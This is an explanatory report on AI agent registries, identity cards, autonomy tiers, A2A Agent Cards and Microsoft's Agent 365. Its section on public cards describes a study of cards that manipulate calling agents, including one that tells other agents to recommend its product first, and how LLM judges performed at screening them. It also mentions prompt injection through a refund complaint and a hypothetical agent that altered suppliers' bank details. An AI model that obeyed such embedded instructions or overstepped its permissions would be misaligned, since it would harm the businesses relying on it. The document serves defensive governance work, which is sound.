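# Agent identity cards and autonomy tiers: what a registry of AI agents should record, and how a tier decides which tools an agent may use

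## Registries, identity cards and autonomy tiers: the basic terms

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and acts through tools. A tool is a function or service the agent can call, such as a database query, a payment or an email. An agent registry is an organisation's or network's list of its agents, and an agent identity card is the full record of one agent in the registry. The card records who is responsible for the agent, what it may do, which models it runs on, what limits and monitoring apply, and who has checked it. It can also include an autonomy tier, a level that defines how far the agent may act without human approval. An organisation can use the tier to decide which tools the agent receives. No single standard defines the card's fields or the number and meaning of the tiers.

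An online shop, for example, might use an agent to handle customer refunds. A support employee passes it a complaint. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the delivery record against the returns rules, pays or refuses the refund, and writes to the customer. It uses four tools: order lookup, delivery tracking, refund payment and email. Order lookup and delivery tracking only read data, some of it personal. The refund tool moves money, and the email tool sends promises on the shop's behalf.

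Suppose a developer on the support team built this agent in an afternoon, gave it her own login to the payment system, and didn't register it anywhere. Six weeks later, the finance department finds a run of refunds to the same few addresses, all logged under the developer's name. Nobody can tell which refunds she made and which the agent made, whether anyone allowed the agent to pay sums of that size, or which model it was running at the time. To stop the agent, the shop has to cancel the developer's own login. If she has left the company, it isn't clear who should investigate the refunds or stop the agent.

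People already commonly hand their personal and company credentials to agents, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes much of the guidance that American organisations follow on digital identity. NIST proposes giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates it. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that runs on a reused account with broad permissions. The agent places orders outside company policy and changes suppliers' bank details during a data "fix". It has no named sponsor or declared autonomy level, and investigators have to piece events together from chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs.

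Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August 2026 that the federal government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

### The path of one tool call

People stretch the phrase "agent identity" over four different things, and a good deal of confusion about registries comes from that.

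- The registry entry is a record. Someone at the shop fills it in before the agent goes live: its name (say, refund-agent-07), its owner, its approved tools, a ceiling of $100 per refund.
- The credential is the proof of which agent is calling, usually a signed token or certificate.
- The permission policy is the set of rules that turns facts about the agent and the call into a decision to allow, refuse or hold. A permission for one particular agent to call one particular tool, with any limits on how, is a tool grant.
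- The gateway is a service between the agent and its tools that lets each call through or blocks it, according to the policy.

A customer writes that a $45 lamp arrived broken. The model reads the complaint, looks up the order and outputs a request to call the refund tool with an order number and an amount. This request is only text. The software around the model attaches the agent's credential, a token that an identity service issued to refund-agent-07 a few minutes earlier. Only the shop's gateway accepts this token, and it checks the token's signature, expiry time and intended recipient. These checks establish which agent is calling, but not whether it may issue the refund.

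The gateway tells the policy service that refund-agent-07 has called the refund tool to refund $45 on this order. The policy service checks the registry entry, which lists the agent as active, with access to the refund tool and a ceiling of $100, so it returns "allow". The gateway forwards the call, the payment system pays the customer, and the gateway logs the agent, the tool, the sum and the rule that applied.

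Small changes to the case show what each part does. If the token has expired, the call fails at the gateway before the policy is checked. If the token is valid but the sum is $450, the policy blocks the call or holds it until an employee approves it. If the owner suspends the agent in the registry, its token may stay valid for some minutes, but the next call still fails because the policy service reads the registry entry for every call.

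That last case depends on a connection many real systems may not have. If an engineer copied the $100 ceiling into the policy by hand, a colleague can later raise it to $500 there while the card still shows $100, and auditors will rely on a card that is wrong. And if the agent holds its own payment key and can reach the payment system directly, it can bypass the gateway. NIST warns about such keys for other reasons too. A static key does not prove identity, since any person or program that obtains it can use it, and it usually gives access to the whole service rather than just the function the agent needs.

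Existing standards divide along roughly the same lines, so a company that adopts one still needs others for the remaining functions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists the candidates. SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) can create, update and revoke agents' identities across systems, but it neither authenticates agents nor authorises their actions, so it belongs with the registry. SPIFFE supplies credentials by issuing cryptographic identities to running software. OAuth governs the tokens that carry delegated access, and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, already relies on it. Next Generation Access Control expresses policies as a graph of users, objects and attributes. NIST suggests AuthZEN for the link between gateway and policy,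 because it standardises how systems communicate with external decision and enforcement points.

Even together, the four parts don't establish that the lamp was broken. A customer can still get a $45 refund by lying convincingly or by hiding instructions to the model in a complaint (prompt injection). The refund passes every check above because the right agent made a permitted call. As a reader commented beneath NIST's post, "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." The ceiling still limits the cost of each such mistake, which is the case for least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs.

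### What a card records

An identity card's fields fall into six groups, each covering a question that people will ask after an incident and should ask beforehand.

- Owner: which person or team is responsible for the agent?
- Scope: for what purpose, data, tools and limits did someone approve it?
- Model route: which models and versions may handle its requests, including fallbacks, and what rule chooses among them?
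- Guardrails: which checks outside the model can block or change an input, an output or a tool call?
- Telemetry: what records does its activity produce, and where do they go?
- Certification state: who has checked it, which version and scope did they check, and is the result valid, expired or withdrawn?

Almost every description of a registry includes an owner and a scope. In an example from the news site Forkast, a company registers a procurement agent and gives it a cryptographic identity, a human owner (the procurement director) and a scope that begins with reading vendor proposals. The model route is easier to forget. A refund agent that falls back to a cheaper model when the main one is busy may then judge complaints differently, and a check run on the main model does not cover the fallback. For the same reason, a certification that doesn't specify a version is of very little use.

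### Autonomy levels

Numbered scales of autonomy are much older than language models. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, MIT engineers studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described ten ways of dividing a job between a person and a computer. At level 1 the person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it. At level 10 the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone. The step from 5 to 6 matters because the computer no longer waits for approval, so a refund selected while the employee is at lunch would go out before the employee returns.

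In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens applied the scale separately to four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), so one system could have a different level for each. This suits the refund agent because the shop may be willing to let it read orders unsupervised but much less willing to let it pay refunds that way.

The best-known scale is for cars, first published by the engineering body SAE International in 2014. It has six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (the car drives itself wherever a person could). At level 3, the car drives itself under limited conditions and a person must take over on request. At level 4, the conditions are still limited, but nobody needs to take over within them. SAE ties the level to a particular set of roads, speeds and weather, which it calls the operational design domain. "Level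 4" is an incomplete description without the domain, as is an agent's autonomy tier without its scope.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. It names each of its five levels after the role left to the user.

| Level and user's role | The refund agent at this level | Control the level requires |
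|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The employee works the case. On request the agent summarises the order history or suggests a reply, and it does nothing else unprompted. | The user does the planning, and invokes or approves each action |
| 2, collaborator | The two split the case: the agent checks the delivery record while the employee talks to the customer. The employee can edit its work or take over at any moment. | Control can pass both ways, with a shared view of progress |
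| 3, consultant | The agent plans and runs the case but consults the employee on matters of judgement, such as an exception for a loyal customer who missed the deadline. | Ways for the user to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
| 4, approver | The agent handles the case alone and stops only for a refund above a set sum, a missing password or a failure it cannot get past. | Approval requests for consequential actions, on conditions the user can set |
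| 5, observer | The agent pays every refund it judges due. The employee can read the log. | An emergency off switch, and no other means of stepping in |

Consultant and approver are the hardest levels to tell apart in practice. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that is writing a report. At level 3 (consultant), it may ask the user what the report needs to do, while at level 4 (approver), it picks a format and asks the user to confirm. An agent handling refunds would ask "What would be fair to this customer?" at level 3 and "Refund $180, approve?" at level 4.

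Level 4 also covers a wide range. A refund agent that stops for approval above $20 and one that stops above $5,000 are both level 4, but if no refund in a normal month comes near $5,000, the second usually behaves like level 5. A card that records only "approver" omits the most important information, which is when the agent must stop for approval.

The definition of "user" matters particularly in customer service. Feng and colleagues mean whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. In the invented shop, an employee hands over each case, so the employee is the user and the table works. If customers write to the agent directly, as most shops would probably prefer, the customer becomes the user, and a customer approving her own refund is no safeguard. For a tier to be useful in a registry, the person in the named role has to act for the organisation.

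The five levels rest on argument and worked sketches, not on measurements of agents in use. Feng and colleagues placed existing products on the scale from public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025, with OpenAI's Operator at level 2 and the coding agent Devin at level 4. They also leave open how to stop approval from turning into rubber-stamping, a worry that NIST shares. NIST compares it to attacks in which criminals send a victim login prompts until the victim taps "allow" to make them stop. An agent that requests permission too often trains its user into the same reflex, and then the approver level offers less protection than its name suggests. (Feng and colleagues go on to propose certificates in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate.)

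Feng and colleagues' most useful distinction for deciding which tools an agent may use is between autonomy and agency, which they treat as separately adjustable. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and it depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that can call only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. An agent with many tools that keeps checking with its user has more agency and less autonomy.

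If that is right, an autonomy tier does not by itself determine which tools an agent should have. The shop could move its refund agent from level 3 to level 4 without changing its four tools, or keep it at level 3 and add a tool that edits customers' bank details. A rule such as "level 4 agents may call the refund tool" is a decision to link tool access to autonomy. There can be good reasons for that link, but the organisation has to give them, because they don't follow from the definition of the tier.

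A risk tier, unlike an autonomy level, classifies an agent by how much harm it could do in its setting. An organisation uses it to decide how strictly to govern the agent. An agent that answers questions about opening hours can run at autonomy level 5 and be in the lowest risk tier. One that drafts replies to customers threatening legal action may belong in a high risk tier even at level 1, where an employee reads every word before it goes out. People confuse the two scales because more autonomy often means more risk, other things being equal. Feng and colleagues give an example of why the scales should be kept separate. Suppose a level 5 agent can earn money on its own and a level 4 agent can do so only after a user approves. If approval takes one click, the two agents carry similar risks.

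### Where official standards stand

NIST has mostly asked questions so far. Booth and colleagues published the concept paper as a draft in February 2026 for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, and took comments until 2 April. They ask two questions that bear directly on the identity card, "What metadata is essential for an AI agent's identity?" and whether that metadata should be fixed or ephemeral (changing with the task). They also ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment, and whether policies can update themselves when an agent gains new tools.

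The proposed project covers agents inside enterprises, where an organisation controls both the agent and the systems it reaches. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The center plans to produce a practice guide with an example that it builds in its own laboratories from commercial products. The guide would show organisations one way of doing this but would not require them to adopt a particular set of fields.

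The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a 10 November conference talk by one of the paper's authors. On whether identity should be temporary or fixed, Spruce Systems (2026), which sells digital identity software, answered that an agent's identity should stay stable so that auditors can attribute actions to it over time, while its permissions should last only for a task or a session. This fits the tool call above, where refund-agent-07 keeps one registry entry for as long as it exists but uses many short-lived tokens. The answer leaves the first question open, since a stable identity could carry three fields or thirty. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, told NIST that people expect fine-grained results from an identity infrastructure that is still maturing.

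NIST has since moved from asking questions towards giving advice. The August post set out five habits to avoid: shared credentials, long-lived keys, overly broad access, agents that run under a person's local account, and too much reliance on human approval. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which apply to an agent's credential but hardly to its card. The second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), followed on 27 October. Such tenets are non-binding guidance for people who build identity systems. An organisation that wants a registry today still has to choose its own fields and tiers, or borrow them from a protocol or a vendor.

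## The public Agent Card of the A2A protocol

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets one AI agent hand work to another, including one that another company built with different software. An agent that accepts work this way publishes an Agent Card, a small public file that describes what it offers and how other agents can reach it. Google launched the protocol in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June, and IBM merged a rival protocol into it in August. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026. The project now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts, and more than 150 organisations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

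The A2A card's designers built it for a narrower purpose than a registry's identity card, and it covers only a small part of what an identity card needs. It is still an obvious candidate for the role because it has so much support.

### How one agent finds and calls another

Suppose a customer tells the online shop that her parcel never arrived. The refund agent can see the last tracking scan, but only the courier can search its depots, and the courier runs an agent for that.

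The shop's agent first needs the courier's card, and the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives three ways to get it. The courier can put the card at a fixed path on its domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, where any program can fetch it. The shop's agent can look it up in a curated registry. Or a developer can enter the card, or its address, in the shop agent's configuration beforehand.

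Next, the shop's software passes the card's text to its language model, which compares the courier's listed skills with the job. If they fit, the software picks the first address on the card whose transport it supports. The courier lists its addresses in order of preference.

The shop's agent then obtains a credential outside A2A, for example through an OAuth login, and sends the courier's agent a message with the parcel number. The courier's server authenticates every request and decides by its own rules what the caller may do. It opens a task with an ID, and the shop's agent follows the task until it completes, fails or otherwise ends. The result might be a short report that the parcel is in a depot with a torn label. If the courier's agent needs a credential or a person's approval midway, it can pause the task and ask the shop for it.

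Throughout this exchange, the shop learns nothing about the courier's model, tools, memory or plan. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) treats this opacity as the main difference between A2A and the Model Context Protocol, which governs how an agent uses a tool. The courier's agent may call a dozen tools to find the parcel, but A2A covers only the handover of the task and its result.

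### The fourteen fields

Version 1.0 of the card has 14 fields, 8 of them mandatory. The descriptions below follow Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the format. The last column shows an invented card for the courier's agent, with only the mandatory fields filled in.

| Field | Required? | What it holds | The courier's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| name | Yes | A readable name | Parcel Trace Agent |
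| description | Yes | What the agent is for | Finds late or missing parcels |
| supportedInterfaces | Yes | Addresses for requests, each with its transport and A2A version | One HTTPS address, JSONRPC, 1.0 |
| version | Yes | The version of the agent | 2.3.0 |
| capabilities | Yes | Optional protocol features, such as live updates, and any extensions | Live updates: yes |
| defaultInputModes | Yes | Media types it accepts | text/plain |
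| defaultOutputModes | Yes | Media types it returns | application/json |
| skills | Yes | Its abilities, each with an ID, name, description and tags | trace-parcel; "Trace a parcel"; "Searches depot scans for a parcel number"; parcels, tracking |
| provider | No | An organisation's name and website | Left out |
| documentationUrl | No | A link to further documentation | Left out |
| securitySchemes | No | Ways for callers to authenticate | Left out |
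| securityRequirements | No | The authentication that callers must use | Left out |
| signatures | No | Digital signatures over the card | Left out |
| iconUrl | No | A link to an icon | Left out |

This card is valid even though it doesn't name the courier. The optional provider field, which the courier didn't fill in, holds only a company name and a website. The format has no field for an accountable person, such as the sponsor that Microsoft's registry records. It also has no fields for the model, guardrails, telemetry, autonomy level or certification state.

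The version and security fields don't fill these gaps. The publisher chooses the version number, and no rule ties it to the model, so the courier could switch to a cheaper model and still publish 2.3.0. The security fields describe how callers prove who they are, but they don't limit what the agent itself may do.

The card's skills come closest to a scope, but they describe what the agent is likely to do well rather than what someone has approved it to do. Ghumare compares the example requests in a skill to product copy, because they are meant to persuade another agent to send work. As for autonomy, the protocol lets an agent pause for approval, but the card has no standard place to state when it will.

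An agent can also offer a fuller card to callers that authenticate first. That card may list extra skills, but it uses the same 14 fields, so it has the same gaps.

Extensions are a more promising way to fill them. A publisher can attach structured data to the capabilities field under an identifier of its choice. The A2A Project's *Extensions* gives the example of data on compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an extension from the communications company Twilio that publishes how quickly its voice agents respond, so that callers can choose between them. The courier could publish its model, autonomy tier and latest audit in the same way.

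But anyone can define an extension, and no extension can add a core field to the card. The A2A Project also advises against marking an extension as required if it only carries data, so a caller that doesn't recognise the courier's autonomy extension can ignore it. Two couriers might publish their autonomy tiers in different formats, with no caller able to understand both. The information would also still come from the courier itself.

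These omissions suit A2A's purpose, which is to let companies' agents cooperate without revealing how they work. They become a problem when an organisation treats the card as a governance record. According to Google Cloud's *JSON schemas*, its registry accepts uploaded A2A cards in versions 0.3 and 1.0 and makes their skills searchable. This helps a developer find an agent that traces parcels, but someone still has to record who is responsible for that agent.

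### What a signature proves

An attacker could copy the courier's card and change only the address, so that parcel numbers and customers' details go to the attacker's server. Signing the card is A2A's defence against this.

To sign the card, the courier's software removes the signatures field and puts the rest into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no extra spaces. It then signs that with the courier's private key. The signature comes with the key's ID and sometimes a URL where callers can fetch the matching public key. The shop's software rebuilds the same standard form from the card it received and checks the signature against the public key. If anyone has changed the address on the card since the courier signed it, the check fails.

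However, the attacker can sign the altered card with its own key and tell callers to fetch the public key from its own server, so the signature will be valid. To catch this, the shop has to know from another source which key belongs to the courier. The specification allows the shop to keep a store of trusted keys for this purpose.

In part 2 of *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) separates verifying the signature from the later decision about whether to give work to the organisation behind the key. The foundation's announcement more loosely describes signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification", which is accurate only once someone has tied the key to a company.

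*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that even a signature from the right company doesn't make the card true. If the courier signs a card promising to find 99% of lost parcels, the signature shows that the courier made the promise and that nobody has altered it since, but it is not evidence that the agent finds parcels, or even that the agent at that address does what the card describes. AgentFacts, another card format, partly addresses this problem with claims that third parties sign. Signing is also optional, and the specification recommends, but doesn't require, that callers check signatures.

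### Identifiers anchored in hardware

Signing keys are free to make, so a fraudster can create a thousand agents in an afternoon, each with its own valid key, and abandon each one when its reputation goes bad. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes to make identities scarce by tying them to physical devices. It is an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards and has not endorsed the proposal.

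Under Drake's scheme, a registry gives each agent a permanent identifier that is never reassigned. A tier indicates how strong the proof behind the identifier is.

| Tier | What holds the agent's key | Does each identity need its own physical device? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A security chip in the computer, with the manufacturer's attestation | Yes |
| Portable | A physical smart card or security token | Yes |
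| Enclave | A secure area of the hardware | No |
| Virtual | A cloud provider's protected key service or virtual chip | No |
| Declared | Ordinary software | No |

At the sovereign and portable tiers, a fraudster needs a separate chip or token for each agent. The virtual tier offers no such guarantee against the cloud operator, and many company agents would probably be at that tier because they run on rented servers.

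These tiers are unrelated to autonomy, although "sovereign" sounds like the top of an autonomy scale. A refund agent that needs an employee's approval for every payment is sovereign if its key is in the right kind of chip, while an agent that trades shares all night unsupervised is only "declared" if its key is in a file. Drake writes that the tier describes the proof, not the agent's behaviour or worthiness. The same agent can appear at different tiers in different interactions, depending on which of its devices it uses. A company that records both scales in one registry should keep them in separate fields with clearly different names.

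Drake also deliberately limits the central record to the identifier, the enrolment date, the history of the agent's devices, whether the agent is still operating, and a few optional items. The registry may not add the operator's contact details or the agent's capabilities, roles or certifications, but other services can keep these under the same identifier. An administrator cannot revoke an identity. To stop its refund agent, the shop would have to withdraw the agent's tool grants or set its gateway to refuse the agent's calls. Drake's registry could therefore supply an identity card with a durable identifier and a measure of the proof behind it, but the shop would have to fill in nearly everything else.

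### Cards on the public web

Neither a signature nor a chip shows that a card is honest, so a cautious caller has to examine the card's text. The text matters because it goes directly into the calling agent's model before that agent makes any request. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for three broad kinds of manipulation. A publisher can try to sway which agent the caller chooses, misdescribe what its own agent does, or hide content from automated checks.

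They requested an Agent Card from each of 36.1 million registered domains in the March 2026 index of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. One publisher had added a sentence to the marketing text in its card telling other agents to recommend its product first.

Two annotators then separately labelled every card benign, suspicious or malicious from its text alone. They agreed on 300 of the 310 (96.8%). This slightly overstates their agreement, because two people who each call about nine cards in ten benign will agree on roughly 83.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.804. This means the annotators closed about 80% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement, which is still good.

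All ten disagreements were over whether a card was benign or suspicious. After discussing them, the annotators labeled 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious. They had initially disagreed about five of the 27 suspicious cards, so the line between pushy advertising and manipulation is not sharp. The labels cover only the text of the cards, since nobody tested the agents behind them.

### How well automated screening works

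Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a screening tool, SECCARD, that checks a card's format, applies fixed rules to its text, and then passes the text to a language model that acts as a judge. The judge has no tools or memory, so a card that fools it can only cause a wrong verdict. The team tested nine models as the judge on the 310 live cards, counting both suspicious and malicious cards as untrusted.

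GPT-5.5 matched the annotators' labels best. It flagged 89.3% of the untrusted cards and 5.0% of the benign ones. Based on the underlying counts, only 64% of the cards it flagged were untrusted.

| | Untrusted cards | Benign cards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 25 | 14 | 39 |
| No alarm | 3 | 268 | 271 |
| Total | 28 | 282 | 310 |

Of the 39 alarms, 25 (64%) were correct. Benign cards outnumber untrusted ones ten to one, so a small error rate on benign cards was enough to produce the other 14 alarms. The share of correct alarms falls as untrusted cards become rarer. If only 1 card in 100 were untrusted and the judge's error rates stayed the same, 10,000 cards would produce about 89 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 15% of the alarms would be correct.

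Whether GPT-5.5 is the best judge depends on what the shop does with an alarm. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 untrusted cards with 14 false alarms, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite caught 23 with 2 false alarms. Gemini was right more often about whether to trust a card (303 cards against 293), but GPT-5.5 was better at telling suspicious cards from malicious ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 45.7% of the benign cards, which would be too many for a system that rejects cards automatically.

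There were only 28 untrusted cards, so each one changes the catch rate by more than three percentage points. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues therefore ran a larger test, writing ten altered versions of each of 60 benign live cards, one for each specific attack on their list. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and raised a false alarm on 1 of the 60 originals. Nearly all its alarms were right, but the test had ten bad cards for every good one, whereas good cards outnumber bad ones on the public web. The planted manipulations may also have been easier to spot than the borderline advertising in the live cards.

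This test weakens the case for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which raised no false alarms on the originals but caught only 68.8% of the altered cards. A shop that expects deliberate attacks would probably do better with GPT-5.5 and an employee to review its alarms.

The choice of judge mattered even more on a set of 260 manipulative cards that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from scratch. All nine judges received the same cards and instructions. GPT-5.5 caught 92.3% of the cards, and Mistral Nemo, a small open model, caught 25.8%. A judge got no credit for calling a malicious card merely suspicious, so the low scores partly reflect mild verdicts. No type of attack was hard for every judge. The set contained no benign cards, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. Because the judges differed so much, a registry entry that records a card as screened is of little use unless it names the judge.

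None of the tests measured whether a manipulated card would have fooled a calling agent. An agent could also publish an honest-looking card and misbehave once it is given a task.

### What the scan could not reach

The 310 cards are a poor guide to how many agents use A2A. Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant to the agents inside apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and companies use it in finance and supply chains. Many such agents have no reason to put a card on a public website.

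The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* recommends the public address for agents that anyone should be able to find, and describes company registries and private configuration for the rest. Even the public address can require a login. Google Cloud's *Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint* explains that a developer needs viewer permission to discover an agent in Google's registry. A registry can also show a short card to the public and a longer one to a business partner.

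The scan probably missed some public cards too. It started from registered domains, so it could miss agents on subdomains, such as the specification's sample agent. Cards in the older 0.3 format lack the supportedInterfaces field, so they would fail a check for all eight required fields.

The scan put the share of untrusted cards at 9%, but the share may be quite different inside a company. An administrator who reviews every card before admitting it could bring it close to zero. But staff may admit cards without reading them, and other employees may then trust those cards more because they come from the company's registry.

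## Microsoft's company-wide agent registry

Microsoft's registry records much more about an agent than an A2A card does, because it serves the organisation that is accountable for the agent. Microsoft Entra Agent ID gives an agent the identity it needs to obtain tokens and hold permissions, while Microsoft Agent 365 contains the registry, with an entry for each agent and controls for approving, blocking or deleting it. For the shop's refund agent, Entra would supply the credential and part of the permission policy, and Agent 365 would supply the registry entry.

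Agent 365 went on general sale on 1 May 2026 at $15 per user per month. Microsoft defines a user as anyone who manages or sponsors agents, or who has agents work on their behalf. Organisations had registered more than 50 million agents by 17 November, according to Microsoft (2026). This count is weak evidence of governance because agents built with Microsoft's own tools (Foundry, Copilot Studio and Agent Builder) join Agent 365 automatically, so an entry doesn't show that anyone has reviewed the agent.

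### Why the registry left Entra

Microsoft announced Agent 365 in November 2025 with an inventory called the "Microsoft Entra registry", which was supposed to list every agent in an organisation (Microsoft, 2025). In practice, administrators found agents listed in several places, including the Entra and Microsoft 365 admin sites. Microsoft says it merged these lists under Agent 365 because customers asked for a single place to look.

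There is probably also a structural reason. Entra manages identities, and many agents don't have an Entra identity. Entra's admin site still shows only agents with one, while Agent 365 also lists agents without one. If the shop's developer builds her refund agent on another platform, it may appear in Agent 365 without an Entra identity. The shop would know about the agent but would have no identity to disable if the refunds went wrong.

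Identities, permissions and Conditional Access stayed in Entra. Conditional Access is a system of rules that allows, limits or blocks access based on who is asking and how risky the request looks. Administrators need no particular licence to view the full list in Agent 365, but they must pay to apply most of these controls.

### What an entry contains

*What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) lists the fields of a registry entry: the agent's name, description, publisher, platform, ownership, availability and deployment status, permissions in Microsoft Graph (the interface to a company's Microsoft 365 data), access to data and tools, security and compliance details, certifications, and usage. The list ends with "and more". These fields cover most of the six groups on an identity card, some more fully than others.

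| Group on the identity card | What Microsoft records | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Owner, in Agent 365; sponsor, in Entra | Agent 365 copies the owner from the platform. A person names the sponsor, or Entra fills one in |
| Scope | Description, permissions, data and tool access, who may use the agent | Developers describe the agent and declare the permissions it needs; administrators grant them and choose the users |
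| Model route | No listed field; on some connected platforms, the models the agent has called | Activity records |
| Guardrails | Security and compliance details, including risk flags | Administrators apply policies; Microsoft's security products raise the flags |
| Telemetry | Sessions, active users, errors | Automatic measurement |
| Certification state | Certifications | Pozin and Baroudi don't say who issues them or which version they cover |

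The model route is the biggest gap. An auditor with a record of the models an agent called last week can see whether it fell back to a cheaper one, but not whether anyone had approved the fallback.

Microsoft automatically collects each agent's owner, build platform, place of publication, lifecycle state and intended users, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion*. This information can be wrong. If the source platform still lists a developer as the owner a month after she left, the registry will copy her name. Pozin and Baroudi note that some entries lack certain fields, depending on the platform and on how the agent was built and registered.

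### Owner, sponsor and manager

Most registries have one field for the responsible person. Entra has three, and Microsoft gives each role different powers.

| | Owner | Sponsor | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Technical operation | The agent's purpose, and whether the company still needs it | The agent's place in the organisation chart |
| Who can hold the role | People or software, but not groups | People or certain kinds of group | One person |
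| Change credentials and settings | Yes | No | No |
| Disable the agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delete the agent | Yes, permanently if necessary | Yes, but an owner can restore it | No |
| Mandatory | No | Yes | No |

At the shop, the developer would be the owner and the head of customer support the sponsor. When finance reports a run of strange refunds, the head of support is the one who can say whether they are normal for the season. He can disable the agent at once without access to its credentials. Microsoft's documentation contradicts itself on whether he could then switch it back on. One passage lists enabling agents among a sponsor's powers, but another says that owners can re-enable a disabled agent "unlike sponsors".

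The manager has the least power of the three. An agent can have a second account, a user account, for systems that only accept users. Microsoft suggests assigning a manager to an agent that works among employees through this account. The manager can request access for the account and sees the agent listed among their reports, but can't change or delete the agent.

Microsoft requires a sponsor so that every agent has someone to answer for its business purpose. IT staff can't tell from the settings whether, for example, the support team still needs a refund agent. Microsoft doesn't explain why the owner is optional, but it's probably because others can do the owner's job. An administrator with the right role can change an agent's credentials or delete it, and a management service can be the owner and do the same without human help.

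A developer can meet the sponsor requirement without choosing anyone. If she creates the agent under her own login and names no sponsor, Entra makes her the sponsor, so the person who built the agent also decides whether the company should keep it. Entra doesn't make administrators with agent-management roles sponsors by default, because they would soon be responsible for hundreds of agents they know nothing about. A service that creates agents without a user present has to name a sponsor.

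Entra has two workflow templates that notify the sponsor's manager and any cosponsors and automatically transfer the sponsorship when a sponsor changes jobs or leaves, but the company has to set up the workflow. A simpler precaution is to make a group the sponsor, which gives every member a sponsor's rights, although members of a large group can easily assume that someone else is watching the agent.

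Agent 365 has a rule for reassigning ownerless agents, which can exist despite the sponsor requirement. That requirement applies when someone creates an Entra identity, and the registry also lists agents without one. Even an agent with an Entra identity and a sponsor can lack an owner. As of May, the reassignment rule covered only agents from Agent Builder, Microsoft's simplest tool for building agents.

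### Blueprints

Suppose the shop expands and wants a separate refund agent for each of twelve countries. In Entra, the developer sets up one blueprint, which is a template for a type of agent, and creates twelve identities from it. Even a single agent identity has to come from a blueprint.

The twelve agents have separate identities but share credentials, which are stored on the blueprint. When the Norwegian agent needs a token, its software presents the blueprint's credentials to Entra and receives a token for that agent. Anyone who stole these credentials could presumably obtain tokens for all twelve agents, so the separate identities help more with attributing actions than with containing a theft.

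The developer declares on the blueprint which permissions the agents need, and can mark some as inheritable. The agents receive none of them until an administrator reviews the list and consents, either for one agent or for the blueprint as it exists in that company. If the administrator consents to an inheritable permission for the blueprint, all twelve agents receive it, and so will a thirteenth that the developer creates next year. This is convenient when the agents do the same job, but less so if the thirteenth serves a country where the shop wants an employee to pay every refund.

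A shutdown works the same way. If an administrator disables the blueprint, none of the twelve agents can authenticate, which is useful when they all share a fault. If only the Norwegian agent has a problem, its sponsor can disable that identity and leave the other eleven running. Deleting an agent's identity leaves its user account in the directory. The account can't sign in, but Entra doesn't show it as disabled or deleted, and an administrator has to remove it by hand.

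These user accounts can also get access that didn't come through a blueprint. Many companies use dynamic groups, which add members by rule, such as "everyone in customer support". *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026) warns that an agent's user account can match such a rule and gain access to the group's applications and files without the group's owner noticing. Since a dynamic group can also be a sponsor, an agent could in principle become one of its own sponsors.

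### Microsoft's own agents

Microsoft runs hundreds of thousands of agents internally, and its IT department, Microsoft Digital, manages them with Agent 365. This is the largest use of the product that anyone has described in detail, and Redmond Channel Partner's account covers the work involved.

Administrators use the registry to find ownerless, unused and duplicate agents. There are too many agents to review by hand, so administrators rank them by permissions, connections and usage, and handle routine cases with rules, scripts and bulk actions. They also watch for agents whose use is growing quickly. Cowork became Microsoft's most widely used agent within weeks of its release, and administrators analysed the sessions and locations of its 58,000 active users in minutes.

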